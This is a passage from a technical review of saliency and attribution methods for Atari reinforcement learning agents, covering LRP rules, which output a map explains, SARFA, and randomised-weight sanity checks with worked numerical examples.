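Adding up the messages from all active units gives xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ is the derivative with respect to xᵢ, so relevance in the layer below is again activation times gradient. Inactive units pass on neither relevance nor gradient. The small denominators that make the basic rule look unstable cancel, as long as every layer above uses the same rule.

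HiResCAM multiplies activation by gradient at the last convolutional layer and sums the products over the feature maps, so basic LRP produces the same map if it is stopped at that layer. In both methods, the contributions hold only for the set of units that the current frame activates. Rules such as α1β0 differ from gradient times input because they discard part of the calculation, and they need a separate justification.

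### The deep Taylor justification

Montavon and colleagues describe the earlier choice of rules as mainly heuristic and try to derive rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a linear one. They choose a root point x̃, an input close to the actual input x for which the function f is zero. To first order,

f(x) ≈ Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

and each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel p. A good root would be the same picture without the object that the network detected. For a whole network such a root is hard to find, and the nearest one may look identical to the original image. Deep Taylor decomposition instead finds a root for each unit in terms of the layer below, and expands the unit's relevance there. The permitted directions of search determine the propagation rule.

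Montavon and colleagues derive α1β0, which they call the z⁺ rule, by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights until the unit reaches zero. In the three-feature example, this happens when the ball has fallen from 2 to 4/3 and the paddle from 1 to 2/3, with the bricks still at 2. The decreases, 2/3 and 1/3, are exactly the relevances in the table, and the bricks receive nothing because their value does not change. To derive w², they use the nearest root, where the ball is 5/3, the paddle 2/3 and the bricks 7/3. Every input has moved by 1/3, so each receives 1/3. With real pixels, such a point could require a brightness below black or above white, so w² does not suit pixel inputs.

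The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The output is positive, which a policy network does not guarantee.
- Activations are non-negative, which holds after a ReLU.
- Biases are zero or negative, so that each unit is certain to have a root. Montavon and colleagues enforced this when they trained their small networks. For large image classifiers they treated positive biases as additional units that absorb relevance. Standard Atari training puts no limit on the biases.
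- A unit's relevance equals its activation times a factor from the layers above, and this factor stays constant when the activations change. In fact it varies with them, and Montavon and colleagues assume that the variation is weak.

They also require every score on the map to be zero or positive, and acknowledge that this assumes the model has no contradictory evidence. That may be reasonable for a network that detects whether a digit is present. But an agent choosing between moves often has evidence against one of them. For example, a shark to the left of a submarine can be evidence against moving left, and a map without negative scores cannot show that.

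Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, reject the derivation on more general grounds. Earlier work by Sixt and colleagues had shown that positive-only rules can lose information from a network's later layers, and Sixt and Landgraf wanted to know why a method with a theoretical foundation would do this. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and they prove that the expansion is valid only if its root lies in the same region as the input. The practical version of deep Taylor decomposition does not check this. In a small network, they found a substantial number of inputs whose roots lay outside the input's region.

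They also show that the map depends almost entirely on the choice of roots. If the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input, which generalises a 2016 result by Shrikumar and colleagues for the basic rule. If the roots can move with the input, as those behind α1β0 do, a suitable choice can produce any map. The deep Taylor argument still helps explain what the rule compares the frame with, but it does not guarantee that an α1β0 map is faithful.

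### Following only the strongest contribution

An α1β0 map of a game can still be cluttered, since every input that contributes positively receives some relevance. Huber and colleagues introduced a more selective version, the argmax rule, for reinforcement learning agents in 2019 and used it again for the Pacman agents in their 2021 user study. The rule passes a unit's relevance only to the input that contributes most to it, so in the three-feature example the ball receives all the relevance.

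The argmax rule conserves relevance, and its map is easier to read because it marks fewer things, but the map can change abruptly. If training lowers the ball's weight from 0.51 to 0.49, its contribution falls from 1.02 to 0.98, just below the paddle's contribution of 1. The unit's entire relevance then moves from the ball to the paddle, although the unit's output has changed by only 0.04. A real network has many units, which would smooth out some of these jumps, but a shift between objects on two argmax maps is still weak evidence of a comparable shift in the policy. Like α1β0, the argmax rule also gives an inhibiting feature no relevance if any other feature contributes positively.

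Beylier and colleagues prune less severely. They pass relevance from the output to the 512-unit layer and keep the units that together account for at least 90% of it. They then compute a pixel map for each of these units and weight it by the unit's relevance. This removes many minor contributions without assigning all the relevance to a single unit.

### Contribution and sensitivity

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, whereas LRP is meant to measure how much the pixel contributes to the current output. Bach and colleagues give two reasons why gradients can't be used to measure contribution. The size of the output has no direct relation to its slope, so a Q-value can be high while its gradient is almost zero. Following the gradient also need not lead to a nearby input where the output is zero, which they use as the point of comparison.

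In the three-feature example, the gradients are the weights, 1, 1 and −1. They would be the same if the ball were barely visible, whereas the ball's contribution under the basic rule would shrink towards zero. The gradient measures sensitivity, which helps identify slight changes in the scene that would alter a score. People who ask what the agent is using usually want something closer to contribution. The brick weight changes from 0 to −1 between the two checkpoints, and the gradient changes with it, so a plain gradient map would reveal a dependence that α1β0 hides.

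The opposite happened with the Breakout tunnel, which the LRP maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues highlighted in well-trained networks and their gradient maps never did. They take this as an advantage of LRP, and it could be one, since a region may add to the predicted value even if small changes to it have little effect. But the two methods also treat black pixels differently, and the w² rule would assign some relevance to the tunnel even if the network responded only to the bricks around it.

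An object's relevance can differ from the amount by which the output would fall if the object disappeared. Under the basic rule, the two are equal when the example unit is the final output, because removing the ball lowers the score from 1 to −1, a drop of 2. If the unit is instead hidden and has a ReLU, removing the ball lowers its activation from 1 to 0, a drop of 1, but the basic rule still assigns the ball a relevance of 2, and α1β0 assigns it 2/3.

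## Which output is explained: action scores, action differences or state values

A policy network produces several numbers for each frame, and a saliency map concerns only the one chosen as the target output. Papers don't always state the choice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) complains that work on image classifiers often leaves unclear whether a map explains a class's logit, which is its score before the softmax, or its probability. Reinforcement learning adds further candidates. For an agent that has just moved right, the main ones are:

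| Target output | Question that its map addresses |
|---|---|
| Q-value of "right" | Why does the network predict this much return after moving right? |
| Logit of "right" | Why is this raw score high? |
| Probability of "right" | Why is the agent likely to move right? |
| Score of "right" minus score of "left" | Why right and not left? |
| State value | Why does the critic expect this much return from here? |

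### The Q-value of the chosen action

Suppose a DQN playing Breakout estimates Q(left) = 10.0 and Q(right) = 10.2, so the agent moves right. A map of Q(right) explains the whole 10.2, but only 0.2 of it separates the two actions. The agent expects the other 10.0 whichever way it moves, so the map may mostly show why the state is good.

| Target output | Bricks | Ball | Paddle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
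| Q(left) | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| Q(right) | 8.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| Q(right) − Q(left) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

On the map of Q(right), the bricks receive 78% of the relevance, although they have no effect on the choice between left and right.

In real agents, the differences between action values can be even smaller relative to the state value. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that the gap between the best and second-best Q-values of an agent playing Seaquest averaged about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. Lapuschkin and colleagues started their LRP maps from the highest Q-value, so the relevance they found on the Breakout tunnel may reflect the points expected from a tunnel and have little to do with the choice of the next move.

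### Subtracting one action from another

A contrastive target is the difference between two action scores, so whatever contributes equally to both is removed. In the example, the bricks cancel out, the ball favours moving right and the paddle's position slightly favours moving left.

For plain gradients, HiResCAM and the basic LRP rule, the map of the difference between two action scores is one action's map minus the other's. The same holds for Grad-CAM if the subtraction comes before the ReLU and the rescaling, but it does not hold for the α1β0 rule. If the three features fed the output units directly, α1β0 would give each Q-value the contributions in the table, and subtracting the maps would give 0, 0.4 and −0.2. Adding an output unit that computes Q(right) − Q(left) and starting from there would give a different map. The paddle's contribution to that unit is negative, so α1β0 would drop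 it and assign the full 0.2 to the ball. Anyone who reports a contrastive α1β0 map therefore needs to say which of the two methods they used.

With more than two actions, the user also has to choose what to compare the explained action with. The runner-up is the natural choice when the decision is close. Another option is the average over all actions, which Wang and colleagues built into their "dueling" network. One branch of the network estimates the state value, and another estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the others. The network subtracts the average advantage from each action's advantage, then adds the state value to get the Q-values.

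Wang and colleagues made separate gradient maps for the value and advantage branches in Enduro. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little when the road ahead was clear, but highlighted a car directly in front of the agent. They showed only two frames, but the maps are consistent with the game, since steering hardly matters on an empty road. A standard DQN has no such branches, but a user can still explain one Q-value minus the average of all the Q-values.

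### Logits

In an actor-critic agent, the softmax converts the logits z into action probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that number depends on the frame. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that such additions can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier's decisions, and they call individual logits "meaningless on their own". For example, if every logit rose by 5 whenever the score display showed a high number, a logit map could highlight the display even though it had no effect on the policy's action probabilities.

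*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an image classifier altered so that its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The alteration radically changes the Grad-CAM maps for the logits, but the probabilities and the maps for them stay the same.

That was deliberate tampering, but ordinary training may produce a milder version of the same effect. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training through a softmax does not constrain shifts common to all logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, add that two training runs could end with the same probabilities but very different attribution maps for the logits. The actor's training also depends on its logits only through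 the probabilities, so a shift common to all of them could change between checkpoints without affecting how the agent plays. All this work concerns image classifiers, so it shows that such drift is possible in an agent, but not that it is large.

The difference between two logits avoids the problem because any shift common to both cancels. The difference z_right − z_left is also the logarithm of the probability ratio π(right)/π(left).

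The perturbation method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) lacks this protection. It scores a blurred region by half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. If a blur raised each of four logits by 1, the region would score 2, although the policy had not changed. Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because the maps were sharper, a reason based on how plausible the maps look.

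### Probabilities

Using the probability as the target also removes shifts common to all the logits, but the strength of the map then depends on how confident the policy is. The derivative of an action's probability π with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π). This is 0.19 at π = 0.25, peaks at 0.25 when π = 0.5, and falls to 0.01 at π = 0.99. If an agent's probability of moving right rises from 0.25 to 0.99 between two checkpoints, the raw map can become about 19 times fainter even if the logits depend on the ball as before.

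Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the full relationship for Grad-CAM. Let E_a be the map for the logit of action a before the ReLU. The map for the action's probability is then

π_a · Σ_b π_b (E_a − E_b)

where the sum runs over the other actions. A probability map is thus already contrastive. It compares the chosen action with every alternative and gives likelier alternatives more weight. The weights add up to π_a(1 − π_a), which is why the whole map fades as the policy becomes certain.

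Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 hides the fading until the numbers become too small to be useful. In one of Cai's examples, a classifier identified an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and Grad-CAM on the probability failed to highlight the animal. Cai fixes this by using the logit plus the logarithm of the probability as the target. This keeps the map visible but brings back the common shift that the probability had removed. As π approaches 1, the map turns into the plain logit map, so maps from an unsure checkpoint and a confident one would explain different quantities.

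A simpler remedy for an agent is to divide the raw map by π(1 − π). For gradient methods, this is the same as using the log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), as the target. The resulting map is a weighted average of the differences between the chosen action's map and the others, without the factor that made the raw map fade. The weights still shift as the relative probabilities of the other actions change.

Some experiments support explaining probabilities rather than logits. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark*, Grad-CAM-type methods performed better on probabilities. For game-playing agents, *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that softmax outputs gave better results throughout, but in its appendix the clear advantage seems limited to occlusion, a perturbation method that blanks out one feature at a time.

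### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), the best-known attempt to make an agent's saliency maps specific to the chosen action. SARFA is a perturbation method that needs only the agent's Q-values. In the paper's opening example, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two enemy pieces. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods marked it as important because removing it makes every move worse.

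SARFA removes or blurs one feature at a time and makes two measurements:

- **Specificity.** It applies a softmax to the Q-values and records how far the chosen action's share falls. This fall is Δp. If the perturbation lowers all Q-values equally, Δp is zero.
- **Relevance.** It applies another softmax to the remaining actions and measures how much their distribution changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. It converts this into K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if nothing changed and approaches 0 for large changes.

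The feature's score is the harmonic mean, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either number is low. In the Breakout example, removing the bricks would lower both Q-values by 8, so Δp and the score would be 0. Removing the ball would leave Q(left) at 8.6 and Q(right) at 8.4, and the share of "right" would fall from 0.55 to 0.45. K is 1 because there is only one other action, so the ball would score about 0.18.

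Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players with 15 puzzles. Players solved 72.41% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 56.67% without a map and 40.84% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues. With maps based on the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues, they solved 24.60%. Puri and colleagues describe the Q-value maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts their table.

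In a second test, on 100 chess puzzles, SARFA agreed more closely than the other methods with three expert players about which pieces mattered. Maps score well in both tests when they highlight the pieces a good player would consider, which suits puzzles with one correct move. The tests are weaker evidence of faithfulness. Stockfish also differs from an Atari policy network because it searches through future moves. The evidence for Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders consisted of example images.

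Chen and colleagues later compared SARFA with plain occlusion without relying on human judgement. For each object in a frame, they found the action that the object's attribution favoured most. They then combined these results into a single action for the frame, giving priority to objects near the agent, and checked whether it was the action the agent took. They tested five pairings of game and agent, each with two rules for combining the results, and SARFA scored below occlusion in eight of the ten comparisons. In Breakout, for instance, SARFA matched the agent's action in 34% of frames under one rule, compared with 46% for occlusion.

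The relevance term is also debatable. In the chess position, removing a black pawn would raise the value of a different bishop move but not of the move Stockfish played, so SARFA gives the pawn a low score. But the pawn is part of the reason Stockfish did not play the other move, and a map of the difference between the two moves would mark it. The softmax is also a problem because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, Q-values of 10.0 and 10.2 would become 100 and 102. The agent would still move right, but the softmax probability of moving right would rise from 0.55 to 0.88, and the SARFA scores would change with it.

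### State values and shared layers

Explaining the critic's state value can help show why the agent expects a high return from a position, but not why it moved right, because the critic doesn't choose actions. Greydanus and colleagues therefore drew separate maps for the actor and the critic, which differed both during and after training. In one Space Invaders frame, the actor's map highlighted the next alien to shoot, while the critic's still highlighted one that the agent had just destroyed. In Breakout, the critic's map, rather than the actor's, highlighted the far left of the brick wall while the agent dug its tunnel there. This is consistent with the suspicion that the tunnel highlighted on Lapuschkin and colleagues' Q-value maps has more to do with expected points than with the choice of a move.

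A map can separate the reasons for the action from the reasons for the state value only if it starts from an output head, because the two heads of the A2C and PPO agents share their 512 units. Suppose one of these units has activation 4, a weight of 0.5 to the state value and a weight of zero to every logit. It adds 2 to the state value and has no influence on the action. A map that started from the total activation of the 512 units would include whatever activates this unit, and so would mix the two sets of reasons. Starting from a difference between two logits gives the unit no relevance.

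### Location, property and plan

Even with the right target, a saliency map only marks locations, so it does not show whether the network used position, speed, colour or some combination of them. For example, one Pong agent might follow the ball's current height, while another uses the ball's speed to work out where it will arrive. Both depend on the ball's pixels, so both maps can highlight the ball. The map of a third agent, which responds to any bright spot in that part of the screen, whatever its shape, can highlight the ball too.

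Keeping the four input frames separate helps a little. If the ball in the oldest frame has high relevance, the network may be using movement, but it could also be using each frame as further evidence of the ball's position. Under the w² rule, the first layer's weights also affect how relevance is split between frames.

Greydanus and colleagues also used agents with a memory, and they made their maps by blurring only the current frame. In Pong, the maps strongly highlighted the agent's own paddle but barely highlighted the approaching ball. They concluded that the game was so predictable that the agent hardly needed to watch the ball. Another explanation is that the agent's memory may already have held the ball's position and speed from earlier frames. Blurring one frame would then have had little effect even if the policy depended heavily on the ball.

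A highlight also does not show what the agent will do about an object. Chen and colleagues observe that people fill this gap with their knowledge of the game, for example by assuming that Pac-Man is about to eat a highlighted piece of food. When they replaced the human guess with their voting rule, the rule recovered the agent's action from the maps in at most 46% of frames in the three Atari games, whichever method produced the maps. A better rule might recover the action more often, but the action was not obvious from the maps.

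Attribution reveals even less about an agent's plans. A Q-value of 10.2 sums up expected rewards over many future steps, but attribution divides that number among the pixels of the present input, not among the future events expected to produce the rewards. The total can be the same whether ten points would come from bricks the ball is about to hit or from a tunnel the agent has yet to finish. Saulières separates explanations based on expected outcomes from those based on feature importance, and *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most contrastive explanations of agents compare the outcomes of two actions. Such an explanation could state that moving left would lose the ball within a second. A difference map of the same frame might highlight the ball and the paddle but would not contain that prediction.

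## Does a map depend on what the network learned? Randomised-weight tests

A saliency method can reveal a change in a network's weights only if its maps depend on those weights. Suppose training changes only the output layer of a Pong agent between two checkpoints, and the agent starts moving towards the ball instead of away from it. A method that ignores the output layer gives the same map at both checkpoints.

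Beylier and colleagues present their fixed set of frames partly as a safeguard against methods that only outline objects, because the outlines in a fixed frame stay the same throughout training. But the safeguard helps only when the measured attribution changes. If the attribution stays flat, either the agent's use of the object was stable or the method was insensitive to the weights that changed.

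### Replacing learned weights with random ones

The standard check for this problem is the randomised-weight test, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a map with a trained image classifier, replaced learned weights with random ones, made a new map of the same image and compared the two. If the maps are alike, the method does not depend on the weights that were replaced.

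Cascading randomisation randomises the output layer first, then one more layer down at each step, until the whole network is random. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of a single layer and keeps the learned weights in the others, which isolates that layer's effect. Adebayo and colleagues applied both to Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. One of the smaller networks had two convolutional and two dense layers, so it was almost as deep as the standard Atari network.

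They compared the maps by Spearman rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores. For photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a measure based on the directions of edges. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical maps.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail. The maps from both methods did not change however much of the network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical for early layers, but their own Guided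 Backpropagation maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

Rosynski and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation highlighted the oxygen bar in the Atari game Seaquest, while Grad-CAM did not. Randomised-weight tests weaken this as evidence that the agent used the bar, because a method that marks sharp-edged shapes regardless of what the last layer does with them could highlight the bar even if the agent ignored it.

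Grad-CAM's pass was also ambiguous, because its maps for Inception v3 scored about as high on SSIM as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large blank areas, which may be enough to raise SSIM. In an Atari agent, randomising the two dense layers would change only the 64 weights αₖ that Grad-CAM applies to the feature maps. The feature maps would not change, so a cell where all of them are zero would stay blank.

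Almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the signed rank correlation between the original and new gradient-times-input maps fell to zero, but a bird in the photograph remained recognisable on the map. They found that the input image dominates the product, especially when most of the image is black. Most of an Atari screen is also black, and the basic LRP rule gives the same maps as gradient times input, so it could outline the ball, paddle and bricks in a Breakout agent that has learned nothing. Anyone comparing such maps across checkpoints therefore needs the signed scores, because the outlines will look much the same throughout.

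### How positive-only rules lose the later layers

Adebayo and colleagues tested only one LRP rule, the ε rule, and only on digits. Sixt and colleagues tested several others and found that most fail. They also explained why, starting with α1β0, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions.

For a given frame, α1β0 divides each unit's relevance among the units below it in shares that are never negative. The shares between two layers form a matrix Z⁺, with one column for each upper unit. Multiplying the matrix by the relevance of the upper layer gives the relevance of the lower one. The whole backward pass is therefore a product of matrices:

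r = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ … Zₙ⁺ v

Here v holds the target output in the position of the explained action and zeros elsewhere, and r is the map.

Because the matrices have no negative entries, each column of a product such as Z₁⁺Z₂⁺ is a weighted sum of the columns of Z₁⁺, with no negative weights. It therefore lies inside the cone spanned by those columns. Each further matrix narrows the cone, until all the columns point in nearly the same direction.

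A matrix whose columns all point in the same direction has rank one and can be written as cγᵀ, where c is that direction and γ holds the length of each column. Multiplying it by any vector v gives

cγᵀv = (γᵀv) · c

The factor γᵀv is a single number, so the later layers can change only the map's strength and sign, not its pattern c. Rescaling the map then removes differences in strength.

A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other unit in that lower layer. The map for "left" starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and the map for "right" starts with all its relevance on the second.

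| Layers passed | Map for "left" | Map for "right" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.563, 0.438 | 0.438, 0.563 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.484, 0.516 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 | 0.001 |

Negative shares can prevent the collapse. Shares of 1.5 and −0.5 also add up to 1, but they would double the gap at each layer instead of halving it. The basic LRP rule allows negative shares, but α1β0 does not.

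The proof by Sixt and colleagues requires that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when their units pass relevance to entirely different inputs. Dense layers meet the condition. In a convolutional layer, units at distant positions share no inputs, so relevance mixes more slowly across the image. If the filters are one cell wide, relevance mixes only between feature maps at the same position.

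If the collapse is complete, contrastive maps also fail to explain why an agent chose one action over another. With Q(right) = 10.2 and Q(left) = 10.0, the two α1β0 maps would be 10.2 and 10.0 times the same pattern. Subtracting one from the other would leave 0.2 times that pattern, which would look exactly like the map for either action after rescaling.

### Which LRP rules and networks the problem affects

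Sixt and colleagues tested three networks, using 200 images for each. Two were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are deep classifiers of photographs. The third was a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on low-resolution images from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

One experiment kept the weights unchanged and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. For the affected methods, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1. On VGG-16, for example, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for a photograph of a cat and a dog. In the cascading test on VGG-16, the affected methods' maps stayed similar to the originals even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

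They also measured the collapse directly by propagating two random relevance vectors back from an upper layer and computing the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 if the two point the same way. On the small network, the median cosine for α1β0 was above 0.999999.

| LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic | No collapse |
| α1β0 | Among the fastest to collapse, including on the small network |
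| α2β1 | Collapses on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 |
| α5β4 | Collapses considerably on ResNet-50 and less on VGG-16, but its maps are noisy |
| Basic in dense layers, α1β0 or α2β1 in convolutional layers | On VGG-16, the dense layers affect only the coarse brightness of regions; on ResNet-50, the collapse remains |

The w² and zᴮ rules also use only non-negative shares, so the theorem covers them. The combination that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for Breakout, α1β0 with w² in the first layer, therefore has no layer in which negative shares could stop the collapse. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it uses ordinary gradients.

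Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why so few people had noticed the failure. Nobody knows what the correct map should look like, so it is easy to blame the network for an odd one. The usual test images show one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. In some applications, it may not matter much if a map ignores the later layers. For instance, simple local features are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and nothing in the image counts as evidence against them. A game screen shows several objects at once, which can favour different actions, so the failure could be more misleading there.

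### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a randomised-weight test depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a good map of a trained network highlights the digit. If a random network also responds to the digit, a good map of that network looks the same, so the similarity is not evidence against the method.

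They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, the example maps from Guided Backpropagation, which had previously failed, highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from the maps of a random network. The plain gradient also passed.

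An Atari screen is more like these images than like a single digit. But Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with networks that differed in every layer, so their maps could have changed because of the early layers alone. Their result therefore does not show that Guided Backpropagation maps depend on the later layers. Comparing checkpoints raises the same problem, because training usually changes all the layers together. An α1β0 map can change between checkpoints because the convolutional filters changed, even if no change in how the agent uses what those filters detect would affect the map.

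Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to devise LRP, object to the measurement itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They compared the randomised-weight test with one that blurs the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the classifier's output falls. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on the randomised-weight test but clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and a related method on the blurring test.

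They give two explanations. First, noisy maps score well with SSIM because two unrelated noisy maps have almost no similarity. A method that generated random dots would get a nearly perfect score, and plain gradient maps are noisy. Second, a map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can depend on it, so a faithful map will leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

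Large activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove this for a unit with random weights that receives two groups of activations, one at least K times larger than the other. Suppose that K is 10, the groups have equal numbers of members and the larger activations make a positive total contribution. By their formula, the chance that the smaller activations contribute more is about 3%. If the smaller activations are 100 times as numerous, the chance rises to 25%. In a game, a ball that strongly activates the last convolutional layer will therefore probably stay prominent on the map even if the dense layers above are random. This is less likely if many background cells are also slightly active.

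These arguments weaken the case for ranking methods by similarity scores, but they do not answer the criticism of α1β0. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for two classes from the same trained network, so random weights could not have caused the similarity. The blurring test may also favour maps that ignore the class. If a photograph contains one object, blurring that object lowers the score of the correct class, so any method that finds the object does well. Binder and colleagues still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomising the weights affects the map at all.

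Recent work still uses the test, but sometimes draws stronger conclusions from it than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied cascading randomisation to a new image classifier and took the low similarity as a sign that the maps show what the model detects, but noisy maps would also have produced low similarity. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that methods with altered backward rules often give nearly identical maps when the weights are randomised. It proposes that these maps represent the input information that the network uses in its decision, not a score for each input. That interpretation might suit a map of what the convolutional layers detect, but it would not explain why the agent chose one action over another. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) still lists failed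 sanity checks as the characteristic fault of altered backward rules, with Guided Backpropagation as its example.

### Tests on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the cascading test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 frames per game. They tested five perturbation methods: occlusion, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME and RISE. LIME and RISE are general-purpose methods that hide many random combinations of regions. The study did not include Grad-CAM or LRP.

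Most of the maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. For policies, the most important exception was the Greydanus method, whose maps depended little on the output layer. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change in the chosen action's output, instead of summing the squared changes in all the outputs, the maps became far more sensitive to the learned weights. Using black patches instead of blur made almost no difference.

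The sum over actions probably causes this problem, because a blur that strongly changes the 512 hidden units will also change some of the outputs, whatever the output weights are. The map then mainly ranks regions by their effect on the hidden units. So a method can be insensitive to the output layer's weights even if it doesn't alter the backward pass or doesn't use one at all.

LIME's maps for trained and random agents were also similar on the edge-based measure. Huber and colleagues attribute this to how LIME divides each frame into regions, whose borders don't depend on the network. LIME passed the test on the other two measures.

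They also ran an insertion test, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. It starts with a frame that is entirely black or random noise and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those that the map scores highest. If the map is faithful, the output for the agent's original action should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. Huber and colleagues measured both the action's Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and its advantage over the other actions. These are some of their averages for Ms. Pac-Man:

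| Output and starting frame | Occlusion | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

In the tests that started from black, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, and occlusion did much better than SARFA for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man. This fits what the two methods are designed to measure. Huber and colleagues also found that the other methods regularly highlighted the score display, while none of the SARFA maps they looked at did.

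Both methods depend on the learned weights, but they did worse than random maps in Ms. Pac-Man when starting from noise. The maps in the table came from versions that hide pixels with black. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey patches, its Q-value result for noise rose to 2.98, but its results for black fell to about the level of a random map. A method can therefore pass the randomised-weight test even if its maps describe little more than the agent's response to one kind of disturbance.

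### α1β0 in a five-layer network

The standard Atari network has five layers with weights, only one fewer than the small network on which Sixt and colleagues found an almost total collapse. But their result doesn't show what happens to an object's share of the relevance. In the convolutional layers, they compared the two relevance vectors separately at each grid position, so a cosine near 1 means that the relevance at one position always divides among the feature maps in the same proportions. The division of relevance between positions can still vary, and it determines how much falls on the ball and how much on the bricks.

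In the Atari network, the two dense layers largely determine how relevance is divided between positions. Under α1β0, an action's relevance goes to the hidden units that support it, and each of those units spreads its part over the 3,136 activations of the last convolutional layer. If the dense weights were random, averaging over the hidden units would remove most differences between actions. For example, if 100 hidden units receive equal relevance and their incoming weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, a single activation's share typically deviates from its expected value by about 15%. The total share of all the activations that an object causes would deviate even less. The map would then mostly show where the activations are large, whichever action was being explained.

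Training can make the maps for different actions differ if some hidden units come to respond only to the ball, others respond only to the bricks, and the actions draw on different units. The amount of information α1β0 loses in a trained agent therefore has to be measured, which requires no new training. An experimenter can compute the object shares for two actions in the same frames, then recompute them after randomising the output layer and again after randomising both dense layers. If the ball's share barely changes, a rise in that share across checkpoints is weak evidence of what the dense layers have learned to do with the ball.

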